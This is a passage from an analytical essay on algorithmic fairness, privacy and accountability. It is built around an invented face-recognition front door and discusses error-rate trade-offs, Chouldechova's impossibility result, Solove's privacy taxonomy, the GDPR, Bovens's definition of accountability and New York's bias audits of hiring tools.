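At the strict cutoff, the software makes no false matches but misses Black people most often. At the looser cutoff, it misses hardly anyone, but nearly all the false matches involve Asian and Black people. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the cutoff decides which kind of inequality results. At the looser cutoff, the standard error of the figure for white people is as large as the figure itself, so the exact ratio between groups is unreliable, though the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

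At the looser cutoff, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but it was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Even the combined rate for Black people therefore describes neither group accurately.

Police forces had a reason to prefer looser settings. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), trained staff check every match, and the government has bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. However, the checks depend on the people who make them. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators had not known that a match was a lead and not evidence,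 according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

None of these tests used a front-door camera, but the invented rates of 1% and 4% are not far-fetched. The best algorithm on police portraits missed about one match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when the new picture came from a kiosk. A front-door camera is probably closer to a kiosk.

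The landlord faces the same choice of cutoff as the police. Loosening it would reduce refusals for everyone, including members of B, but let in more strangers. He could in principle loosen it for members of B alone, but the software would then have to sort people by ethnic origin and treat them differently, which looks a lot like direct discrimination. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* also explains that a system normally uses a single cutoff because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture.

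### When two measures of fairness conflict

So far fairness has meant equal error rates. Another common measure, predictive parity, requires a positive result to be equally reliable for each group. In hiring, for example, the men an employer hires must be as likely to be skilled as the women they hire. Both measures seem reasonable, but in many cases no system can satisfy both.

Suppose an energy supplier uses smart-meter readings to detect households that tamper with their meters. It serves two groups, C and D, of 1,000 households each. In both groups, the detector flags 60% of the households that tamper, and 80% of the households it flags have tampered. The only difference is that 10% of households in C tamper, compared with 20% in D.

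C has 100 fraudulent households and 900 honest ones. The detector catches 60 of the fraudulent households, and these are 80% of its flags. It therefore flags 75 households, 15 of them honest, so it wrongly flags 1.7% of the honest households.

In D there are 200 fraudulent households, and the detector catches 120. It must have flagged 150 households in total, so 30 of those are honest, which is 3.75% of D's 800 honest households. An honest household in D is more than twice as likely as one in C to be visited by an inspector, even though the detector catches the same share of fraudulent households in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

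The general formula is:

wrongful flag rate = share of fraud caught × (1 − reliability) ÷ reliability × fraud rate ÷ (1 − fraud rate)

For C this is 0.6 × 0.25 × 1/9, and for D it is 0.6 × 0.25 × 1/4. If the first two terms are the same for both groups, the result can only be the same if the fraud rates are. The supplier can choose which measure to give up, but it cannot keep all three equal:

| What the supplier keeps equal | Group C | Group D |
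|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught (60%) and reliability of flags (80%) | wrongly flags 1.7% of honest households | wrongly flags 3.75% |
| Fraud caught (60%) and wrongful flags (1.7%) | 80% of flags are correct | 90% of flags are correct |
| Reliability of flags (80%) and wrongful flags (1.7%) | catches 60% of fraud | catches 27% of fraud |

Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system whose positive results are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal rates of false positives or false negatives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar theorem in 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains exceptions, such as a system that never produces a false positive. A perfect predictor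 is also an exception, but none exists for fraud.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. When journalists reported this, the company replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis supports both claims. Because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, the program could not have had both equal error rates and equally reliable scores. Neither side had miscalculated, and they disagreed about which error matters more.

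*Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants equal detection and equally reliable flags should first work out how many false positives this will cause. The supplier would wrongly flag honest households in D more often, only because they belong to a group in which fraud is more common.

The theorem assumes that the fraud rates are known, but a supplier knows only about the fraud its inspectors have found. If they have visited D more often, they will have found more fraud there, and part of the gap between 10% and 20% may come from the extra visits. The supplier could check by inspecting a random sample of homes in each group, though this is expensive and annoys honest customers.

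The conflict matters less for the door. The software checks whether a face belongs to a resident, which has a correct answer, and it does not have to predict any difference in conduct between A and B. Better lighting, pictures and training data could reduce refusals for both groups without making anything else unequal.

### Are equal rates enough?

Critics of statistical fairness object that equal rates are not justice. The landlord could equalise the error rates by making the door worse for A. If it wrongly refused everybody 4% of the time, wrongful refusals would rise from 64 to 160 a day, and no member of B would be better off.

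Equal rates also don't account for who has to face the system. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters, and it put the cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Even an unbiased algorithm would have left Black and Asian customers with most of the false accusations. In a National Physical Laboratory test with equal numbers of searches for each group and no cutoff, white men made up 13% of the people whom the algorithm wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match the pattern of arrests, their share rose to 47%. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm.

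Finally, equal rates can still have unequal consequences, because a refusal does little harm to a healthy adult at noon but a lot to someone with a walking frame at midnight. A system can also be fair between groups and still be a bad idea. Residents might object to the door, for example, because they don't want a landlord to log their movements.

I think these points are valid objections to making equal rates the goal, but not to measuring the rates. A member of B who complains of being shut out about once a week has only an anecdote, but with the figures 1% and 4% they have a case that the landlord must answer. Indirect discrimination law works in roughly this way, since a marked disadvantage obliges the operator to justify the practice. The Home Office likewise cited the UK test's findings when it bought a new algorithm and asked for the inspection. To produce such figures, someone has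 to know which residents belong to which group, which itself intrudes on their privacy.

Requiring B's rate to fall without A's rising would address the worry about making the door worse for A. The other objections need different evidence, such as a record of where the operator has put the cameras or how long people waited outside. A landlord who achieved a 1% rate for both groups would still have to explain why the building needs to recognise faces at all.

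## What does privacy ask for, and which harms does it target?

Even if the vendor repaired the door so that it never refused a resident of either group, the landlord would still have a record of when each of 1,000 people came home. Residents could object to that record on privacy grounds, and a better algorithm would only make the record more accurate.

Disagreements about privacy are mostly over when collecting, using or sharing information about people is improper. Some writers ask whether the person had control over the information, while others ask whether it was shared in a way that its original setting allows. The legal scholar Daniel Solove gave up on a general test and instead listed specific privacy problems.

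### Control and context

The idea of privacy as control goes back at least to 1890, when two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued that people have a right to decide how much others learn about their thoughts and feelings. The legal philosopher Charles Fried later defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present this alongside Ruth Gavison's definition of privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person. The two definitions give different answers when someone shares information freely. A resident who pins her daily timetable to the lobby noticeboard has kept control of it, so she has lost no privacy by Fried's definition, but she has less by Gavison's.

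Consent forms are based on the idea that privacy means control over personal information. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer forms cannot fix this approach, because it wrongly assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. A tenant who agrees to a door that records entry times cannot know who will own the building in five years, or what software will be able to infer from those times by then.

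Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for instance, or under a court order). Changing any one of these can make a flow wrong. A patient's diagnosis properly goes to the doctor, but the doctor should not send it to the patient's employer.

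This account explains some things that the view of privacy as control does not. A neighbour on the stairs may see a resident come home at three in the morning. The resident never agreed to that, but nobody would call it a violation. Almost everybody would call it one if the landlord told the resident's former husband. The account also explains how people can have a claim to privacy in a public street, where each passer-by sees a moment but a network of cameras can record the whole walk. Nissenbaum argued that public surveillance violates a right to privacy for this reason.

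*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, although most American state laws still depend on notice and choice. The theory's weakness is that it depends on settled norms, which don't exist for doors that recognise faces. If most landlords installed them, logging entries might become the norm. Nissenbaum answers that people can criticise a norm by asking whether it serves the purposes of the setting. That seems right, but landlords and tenants may disagree about those purposes too.

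### Solove's sixteen problems

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) aimed to help the law by identifying privacy problems one by one. His later book, *Understanding Privacy* (Solove, 2008), arranges sixteen of them in four groups. The examples below are invented.

| Group | Problem | What happens | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | 1. Surveillance | Someone watches, listens to or records a person's activities | The camera films everyone who stands outside |
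| | 2. Interrogation | Someone presses a person for information | The enrolment form asks who sleeps in the flat |
| Information processing | 3. Aggregation | Someone combines scattered facts about a person | The city joins the entry log to tram records |
| | 4. Identification | Someone links data to a particular person | Every log entry carries a name |
| | 5. Insecurity | The holder fails to protect stored data | All the staff share one password |
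| | 6. Secondary use | The holder uses data for a new purpose without consent | The landlord searches the log for subletting |
| | 7. Exclusion | People cannot find out about their data or have a say in its use | Residents cannot see their own entries |
| Information dissemination | 8. Breach of confidentiality | Someone breaks a promise of secrecy | A caretaker who promised silence talks to a reporter |
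| | 9. Disclosure | Someone reveals true facts that change how others judge a person | Neighbours learn who comes home at dawn |
| | 10. Exposure | Someone reveals a person's nudity, grief or bodily functions | A clip shows a resident weeping on the step |
| | 11. Increased accessibility | Someone makes information easier to get | The landlord puts the log in an app for all tenants |
| | 12. Blackmail | Someone threatens to disclose information | A thief threatens to send the log to a spouse |
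| | 13. Appropriation | Someone uses a person's identity for their own ends | The vendor puts a resident's face in an advertisement |
| | 14. Distortion | Someone spreads false or misleading information | The log names a resident who was elsewhere |
| Invasion | 15. Intrusion | Someone disturbs a person's peace or solitude | The system rings residents at night |
| | 16. Decisional interference | The state interferes in private decisions | A housing authority uses the log to police who lives together |

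The first three groups cover harms from collecting, processing and sharing information. Invasion need not involve information. Inference has no entry of its own, which is a gap for smart technology. Aggregation comes closest, but software can draw conclusions from a single smart meter's data without combining it with other data.

One objection to such a varied list is that "privacy" names many unrelated things. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote of the right to privacy that "nobody seems to have any clear idea what it is". In 1972 a British committee recommended against a legal right to privacy, mainly because nobody could agree on a definition, and the bill to create the right failed.

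Solove concedes that privacy problems have no single feature in common. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a family share overlapping features though no one feature appears in all of them. On this view, it is a mistake to expect privacy to have an essence. This approach helps people who inspect systems, because they can check for insecurity and intrusion without deciding what the two have in common. It is less useful to a parliament, which must define where a right to privacy ends.

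The objection does count against a framework that only tells people to "respect privacy", because the landlord might sign it thinking of burglars while the residents sign it thinking of the landlord. Replacing the word "privacy" with the specific things its writers mean would remove most of that confusion.

### When does a problem become a harm?

Some of these problems leave nobody visibly worse off, and American courts often dismiss privacy cases for that reason. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, a law-review article, therefore wrote a second list, which describes the damage that privacy violations do:

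- Physical harms are injury or death. In one case a data broker sold a man the address of Amy Boyer's workplace, and he went there and killed her.
- Economic harms are losses of money or value, for example when a thief borrows in somebody else's name.
- Reputational harms are damage to a person's standing.
- Psychological harms are emotional distress, and disturbance such as unwanted calls.
- Autonomy harms affect people's choices. The six kinds are coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, where people avoid lawful activities such as speaking freely.
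- Discrimination harms entrench inequality. An employer might use data from a period-tracking app to deny a woman promotion.
- Relationship harms are damage to the relationships that people depend on.

A 2021 US Supreme Court case shows the difficulty in court most clearly. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them sue because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332 could not, because their reports had the same label but had not been sent to anyone outside the company.

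Plaintiffs sued Google for storing their biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify a person) without the consent that an Illinois statute requires. A federal court found no harm because Google had not shared the data. The Illinois Supreme Court, which is not bound by the federal requirement to show harm, decided in another case that people suing under the same statute need not show any actual injury. A Chicago landlord who stored residents' face data without consent might therefore win in federal court but lose in state court.

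Citron and Solove attribute courts' trouble recognising privacy harms partly to scale. Each violation may only slightly annoy any one person, but thousands of companies do it to millions of people. Much of the damage also lies in the future, and nobody can yet say who will misuse the data. Plaintiffs have responded by looking for any tangible loss. People who sued over unwanted phone calls have had to argue that the calls drained their batteries, even though that was not what bothered them. Citron and Solove want courts to recognise the real harms and to stop demanding proof of harm where it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit.

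James Cooper and Joshua Wright criticised the US Federal Trade Commission for treating every surprise as an injury. Their example is an app that records how people use a smart oven and improperly shares the data. They think the market or the legal system can deal with such cases, and that a focus on expectations would cover too much. Citron and Solove reply that a market cannot correct a practice that customers do not know about. This is convincing in the oven case, but they do not show how serious the harm is.

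In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that people can claim compensation for a breach of data protection law only if the breach caused them damage, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year it accepted that fear of misuse after a data theft can count as damage.

For *Beyond the Legal Lens*, Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about online privacy incidents and compared 369 reports from 151 people with both lists. Most of the harm people described was fear and a lost sense of safety. About 13% of the reports mentioned a feeling of being under surveillance, 9% fear of losing money and 6% fear of physical harm. The researchers consider this loss of safety missing from Citron and Solove's typology, although its category of emotional distress already includes fear and anxiety. The participants were paid volunteers who had just read Solove's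 definitions, so the survey cannot show how common each problem is in the population. It does suggest that the most likely harm from an entry log is unease, which is also among the hardest kinds to prove in an American court.

### What connected sensors change

Websites can at least request consent before collecting data, but a camera over a door photographs visitors before they read the notice. Couriers, guests and children have also signed no agreement with the landlord. Similarly, a smart meter records everybody in the home, although only one person holds the contract.

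In *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data* (2014), Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues trained software to infer facts about households, including the residents' social and economic position, from their electricity use. They used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. For many of these characteristics the software was right more than 70% of the time, and for some more than 80%. These figures overstate the software's ability to detect traits that most households share. If 80% of homes had no children, a program that always answered "no children" would also be right 80% of the time. Still, the results show that ordinary readings carry information about people as well as appliances. The researchers wanted to help suppliers give better energy advice, but an insurer could use the same method.

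In 2018 a US federal appeals court considered electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded use every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search of the home, because they reveal what happens inside, but it found the search reasonable.

Contextual integrity has difficulty with data that seem meaningless on their own, as Nissenbaum herself recognises. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), she observes that GPS coordinates escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. People have firm views about who may learn of an illness, but hardly any about who may see a string of numbers from which software could infer the illness.

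Removing names from data protects people less than one might expect. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. To put a name to a record, someone must still learn where the person was on four occasions, which is easy for a colleague or a relative.

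The same thing would happen at the door if the landlord replaced names with code numbers. Suppose that the 4,000 daily entries spread evenly over 16 hours, so that about four residents come in every minute. A neighbour who sees a particular resident enter at 18:42 can narrow the log to about five codes. If the neighbour sees the same resident enter on another day, the chance that any of the other four codes also appears at that minute is less than 2%. Two sightings would therefore usually reveal the resident's code, and with it every other entry in the log. (Real residents keep similar hours, so it might take three or four.)

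Data can also harm a group without identifying anyone in it. The fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes without names. In 2018 people noticed that the map showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had worn trackers on their runs. Individual consent could not have covered this risk, which came from combining everyone's routes.

### The principles of the GDPR

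The best-known legal answer to these problems is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018. It descends from the fair information practices of the 1970s. The principles in Article 5 bind the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. In the case of the door, the controller is the landlord.

| Principle in Article 5 | What the controller must do | At the door |
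|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal ground, deal fairly and inform people | Tell residents that the log exists |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them incompatibly | Not use a security log to monitor residents' guests |
| Data minimisation | Use only data that the purpose requires | Not store a photograph of every arrival |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Correct entries under the wrong name |
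| Storage limitation | Keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires | Delete old entries |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against misuse, loss and damage | Restrict who can open the log |
| Accountability | Comply with the other principles and be able to prove it | Keep evidence of these steps |

Ethics frameworks often count storage limitation as part of data minimisation.

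Article 25 adds data protection by design and by default. The controller must build safeguards into a system both when planning it and when running it, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. By default, the system may process only the data that each purpose requires, which limits how much is collected, how extensively it is used, how long it is stored and who can access it. The instruction to designers is unusually direct, although it sets no numerical limits.

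Article 9 forbids the use of face data to identify people unless there is a special justification, such as explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on when one side depends on the other. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality whose school had used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority considered it invalid because of the imbalance of power. A landlord would probably meet the same objection, unless residents who refused could use an ordinary key without disadvantage.

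The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, changed Article 25 in 2025. Online services that children are likely to use must now take account of the higher protection children need. In the EU, the changes are still proposals, which the European Commission published in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

One of them would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A vendor holding the door's log with codes instead of names might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The member states rejected this change in their October 2026 negotiating position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission also wanted to amend the purpose-limitation rule in Article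 5, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

Another proposal relevant to the door would allow the use of biometric data to confirm somebody's identity if that person has sole control of the data and the means of checking them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*. A door that checked visitors against a template on their own phones might qualify, but one that relied on a landlord's central store of residents' faces would not. The campaign group EDRi (2025) lists this as one of several new ways sensitive data could reach AI systems, and objects that companies could rely on their own statement that the person has control. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the package was more favourable, but recommended that the text make clear that less intrusive checks should come first where reasonable.

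The European Parliament had not taken a position as of 25 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), so negotiations on a final text could not begin.

### Thirty days of entries

The door creates 4,000 log entries a day, or 1.46 million a year. If the landlord deletes each entry after 30 days, the log never holds more than 120,000 entries, about 8% of a year's total. Without deletion, it would hold 7.3 million after five years.

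Whether the log should be kept for 30 days depends on the purpose. That period is defensible for investigating burglaries, since a resident may return from a two-week holiday to find the flat burgled. A full 30-day log is far more than the vendor needs to repair the software, which takes only the refusals, and the 64 wrongful ones a day add up to 1,920 in 30 days. A 2021 New York City law generally requires landlords to destroy data from electronic entry systems within 90 days, which here would allow 360,000 entries.

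Deleting log entries after a month reduces several of Solove's problems. Insecurity is less serious, because a thief who copies the log gets one month of records on each resident instead of several years. Secondary use is harder, because a new owner or a divorce lawyer cannot get last year's entries. There is also less material for aggregation, disclosure and blackmail. The effect on distortion is mixed, because a false entry disappears after a month, but so does the evidence a resident would need to show that the system made a mistake.

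Deleting entries after 30 days hardly changes surveillance, because the system still records every entry and the landlord can still look up who came home last night. It does not change identification, since each entry carries a name, or exclusion, if residents cannot see their own records. It reduces aggregation by removing older history, but the log still keeps 120 entries for each resident. Those 30 days include at least four of every day of the week, which is enough to show a resident's current routine, such as working nights or coming home late every Friday.

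To deal with the remaining problems, the landlord would have to collect less data. He could let the door open without recording who came in, or record only refused entries. Neither step would affect the stored pictures of residents' faces, which the door needs for as long as they live there. If this data were stolen, residents couldn't change their faces as they could a lock or password, so the strongest protection would be to keep the face data on a card or phone that each resident carries.

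## What does accountability ask for, and which harms does it target?

Even if the landlord moved the lamp, bought better software and deleted the log every month, a resident wrongly refused entry would still have nobody to complain to. Accountability concerns who has to explain what went wrong, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

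Few frameworks define accountability, but political scientists have a fairly exact definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition works just as well for a company.

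The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The duty to explain may be legal or informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself by commissioning an audit. The consequences range from criminal punishment to bad publicity. They must be possible but need not happen, so a minister whom parliament questions and then supports has still been held to account. If the minister could not have faced any consequences, Bovens would call the exchange merely providing information.

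Bovens kept the definition narrow because people also use "accountable" as a general compliment, which makes the concept resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls the compliment "accountability as a virtue" and the relationship "accountability as a mechanism". A code of ethics that tells companies to be accountable usually means the virtue. People may never agree on whether a landlord has that virtue, but they can easily check whether he has to answer to anyone.

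Responsibility is one of three related ideas that are easy to confuse with accountability as a mechanism. It can mean only that a task is somebody's job. A caretaker may be responsible for cleaning the camera lens without having to answer to residents for it. Bovens points out that French, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese do not have separate words for responsibility and accountability, which may be one reason why so many international frameworks merge them.

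Liability is a legal duty to pay for damage or accept a penalty. It can result from being held to account, but it can also exist alone, as when an insurer settles a claim and nobody explains what happened. Transparency means making information available. If the landlord posts the door's refusal rates on his website, he is transparent, but Bovens would call him accountable only if a particular forum can question him about them.

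Consulting people beforehand is also different from accountability. A vote on whether to install the door would give residents a say in the decision, but it would not oblige anyone to justify what the door did a year later.

### Harm that nobody notices, explains or corrects

Unlike non-discrimination and privacy, which are about what a system does to people, accountability is about how others respond afterwards. It therefore targets damage that continues because nobody noticed it, explained it or put it right.

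At group A's rate, the door would wrongly refuse members of group B 8 times a day instead of 32, so the gap in rates causes 24 extra refusals a day. If a complaint leads to a repair after 30 days, the gap will have caused 720 extra refusals, compared with 8,760 if nobody complains for a year.

Discrimination is hard to notice from one's own refusals. In a month, a typical member of B has about five refusals, compared with about one for a member of A. She may suspect discrimination, but about six of the 800 members of A will also have five or more refusals that month through bad luck alone. The landlord can tell her in good faith that she was unlucky, and without the refusal rates for each group she cannot show that he is wrong.

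The landlord can also satisfy accountability without ending the harm. Suppose he publishes the rates, answers every letter, explains himself to a housing tribunal and pays the compensation it orders. If the tribunal accepts that a new camera would cost too much this year, he has met every part of Bovens's definition while group B's rate stays at 4%. A landlord who answers to nobody fails the definition even if his door never wrongly shuts anyone out.

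Accountability can also work before the event. Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them badly often change their conduct in advance. Accountability could lead a landlord to test the door on both groups before installing it, but only if he believes that somebody will ask awkward questions about group B.

One objection to this account is that being unable to challenge a system is itself an injury, even if the system makes no mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. On that view, residents are in the landlord's power if they can get home only when his system accepts them and they cannot challenge it, even in a month when it refuses no one. Solove's list of privacy problems includes a similar one, exclusion, which counts as a problem even if it causes no further damage.

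The argument is convincing for a front door, because people cannot easily move house to escape it. It is much weaker for a street lamp that dims when nobody is near, because hardly anyone would feel wronged by the lack of an appeal. Companies also sometimes overestimate what the argument justifies. If the injury is being subject to a power one cannot challenge, a complaints form that never changes a decision does not repair it.

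### Why it is hard to find the actor

Bovens calls it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The door would be a typical case. A caretaker took the enrolment photographs, an electrician chose the position of the lamp, an engineer at the vendor set the cutoff, and the landlord kept that cutoff because it was the default. None of them did anything outrageous, and each can blame somebody else.

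Bovens describes four ways of dealing with this. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own part. Judging each person separately is the fairest, but the forum first has to work out who did what. Holding any member to account for everything is quick but seems unjust to most people. For the door, it is probably best to hold the landlord's company as a whole to account, because a resident then does not need to know who put the lamp in the wrong place.

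Supply chains make matters worse, because the hands belong to different companies. The vendor may have licensed the recognition algorithm from a developer who trained it on pictures that somebody else collected. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which it issued with other American agencies, warns that developers do not always understand or allow for the settings in which customers will use their systems. The customer has the opposite problem. The landlord knows that the entrance is dark, but he does not know that the software copes badly with dark entrances. (The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the providers and the users of certain systems.)

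Vendors also keep some methods secret. In 2016 Eric Loomis argued before Wisconsin's highest court that he could not challenge the score his judge had seen from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The court upheld his sentence but required future reports to carry written warnings about the scores. The court, as the forum, therefore passed judgement without knowing how the program had weighed the facts. The joint statement points out that sometimes even the developer does not fully know how a program does this.

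Secrecy is less of an obstacle than vendors tend to suggest, because a forum rarely needs to know how the program works internally. To judge the door, the forum would need the cutoff, the error rates for each group, and the landlord's reason for not fitting a keyhole.

Finally, no person decides to refuse a particular resident at two in the morning, so nobody can be asked to justify the refusal as their own conduct. It is more sensible to ask people to justify their earlier decisions to install the system, accept the cutoff and leave the entrance unstaffed. Some organisations instead try to have a person approve each decision, as programmers do when they tell coding agents to wait for approval. Nobody could approve 4,000 entries a day, but a caretaker whom residents could call with a bell could deal with the 64 wrongful refusals, which come to four an hour over a 16-hour day.

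### Who answers to whom at the door

Bovens's terms can show any gaps in accountability for the door. The table is for a building in the EU or the UK whose landlord has done only what the law requires.

| Actor | Forum | Must the actor explain? | Can the forum question and judge? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Landlord | Only as far as the contract requires | Yes, but he lacks the knowledge to ask good questions | He ends the contract |
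| Vendor | Residents | No | No | None |
| Landlord | Residents | He must show them their own data on request, but need not explain the refusal rates | They can write to him, but nobody has the job of replying | Bad publicity, or tenants moving out |
| Landlord | Data protection regulator | Yes | Yes, if it learns of the door | Fines, or an order to stop |
| Landlord | Court | Yes, once a resident shows that the door disadvantages her group | Yes | Compensation, or an order to change the system |

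The vendor, who knows most about the errors, owes nothing to the people who suffer them. The landlord answers to a regulator and a court, but both usually wait for somebody to bring a case, and the resident who would bring it can see only her own five refusals. The cheapest improvement would be to make the landlord answerable to residents as well, through a named person who must reply within a week, can open the door in the meantime, and reports each group's refusal rates to a residents' committee. The committee would also need some power, such as the right to have the system switched off.

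Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn had something similar. Their landlord needed the state housing agency's permission to install face recognition at the entrances. In 2019 more than 130 tenants filed objections, and the landlord dropped the plan later that year. This was control in advance, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability, but it worked because the landlord had to make his case to a body that could refuse.

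### New York's audits of hiring tools

An audit is the usual way to give a forum facts it cannot gather itself. An independent auditor examines a system against a standard and reports the result. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, under Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions.

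An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so using one unaudited tool daily for a year could in theory cost an employer nearly $550,000.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40 of 100 white applicants and 28 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.7. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, and any response is left to people who read the figure.

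For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can reasonably claim that the law does not apply. An applicant who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer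 has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers, who suspect that lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 the smaller risk. If so, the published audits show better results than a full set would. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), or about ten companies. Some of the others may not use such tools in New York, so this is not a compliance rate either.

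Even an honest audit with a good ratio can miss discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that passed bias audits but still discriminated by race and role. An invented example with men and women shows how this can happen. A tool screens 100 men and 100 women for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for office jobs. It recommends 40 men and 20 women for the warehouse, and 20 men and 40 women for the office. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 within each job, but it is 1 across both jobs because the tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women.

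The supply chain also complicates accountability. *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* (Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm, 2023) reports that the city's guidance makes employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit and requires them to publicly explain the source of the test data. This gives applicants one clear party to blame, but that party has to explain software it did not write.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was the forum that was supposed to act. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told city councillors that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints.

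In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department, as DLA Piper recounts. An applicant also has to know that software rejected her before she can complain, and few employers had posted notices.

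The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff repeated the review, they found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The Comptroller could expose the department's failures but could not fine employers. In Bovens's account, auditors are usually in this position and depend on others to act on their findings.

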